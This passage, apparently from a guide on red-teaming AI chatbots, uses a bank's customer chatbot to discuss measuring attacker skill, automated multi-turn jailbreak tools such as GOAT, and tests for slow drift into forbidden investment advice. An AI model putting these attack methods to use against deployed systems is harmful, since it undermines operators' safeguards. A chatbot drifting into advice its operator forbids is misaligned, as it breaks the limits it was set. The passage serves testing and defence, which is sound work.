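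*The Attacker Moves Second* explains why this is hard to measure. Open competitions attract beginners, and some entrants submit the same attack repeatedly, so the average submission is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do. Counting attempts can be unfair to programs, which may make thousands and still finish sooner than a person. The bank might learn more by giving a few experienced testers and an automated attacker the same number of hours, then comparing the faults each finds.

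### Conversations with ordinary customers

Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* that most automated methods don't resemble the way ordinary users exploit a multi-turn chat. GOAT is meant to come closer by responding to each answer. SEMA and CoFiBreak write fluent messages but don't take the model's replies into account. Slingshot's commands are easy to understand, though few customers would write that way.

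An unrealistic attack can still reveal a serious fault, because a criminal won't avoid a method just because it sounds odd. Realism matters more if the bank wants to know how often a fault will appear.

A chatbot can also drift without a hostile user. Over a long, friendly conversation about debt, it might gradually start giving investment advice that the bank has forbidden. Suppose the chance of such a lapse is 0.1% at each turn. A test of single messages would find about one lapse per thousand messages, but about 5% of 50-turn conversations would contain at least one. That share would be higher if lapses became more likely as the conversation went on.

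Probe libraries and RL-trained attackers don't usually test for failures that arise in long, ordinary conversations, because both methods start from a failure that somebody wants to cause. A bank's team testing its chatbot could add such conversations to a library, with a judge that checks every answer against the bank's rules. Microsoft's *API Reference* for its testing framework RAMPART describes similar probes, which check that a system shows a desired behaviour over up to 25 turns by default. The team would have to make sure the check covers the whole conversation, because a chatbot that declines to give investment advice at turn 3 may still give it at turn 20.

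Reinforcement learning could also search for drift if the attacker earned rewards for causing it with messages an ordinary customer might send. That could reveal which kinds of conversation are risky, but not how common they are, because the attacker would keep returning to whatever worked. To estimate that, the bank would need a random sample of real conversations, including the longest ones.
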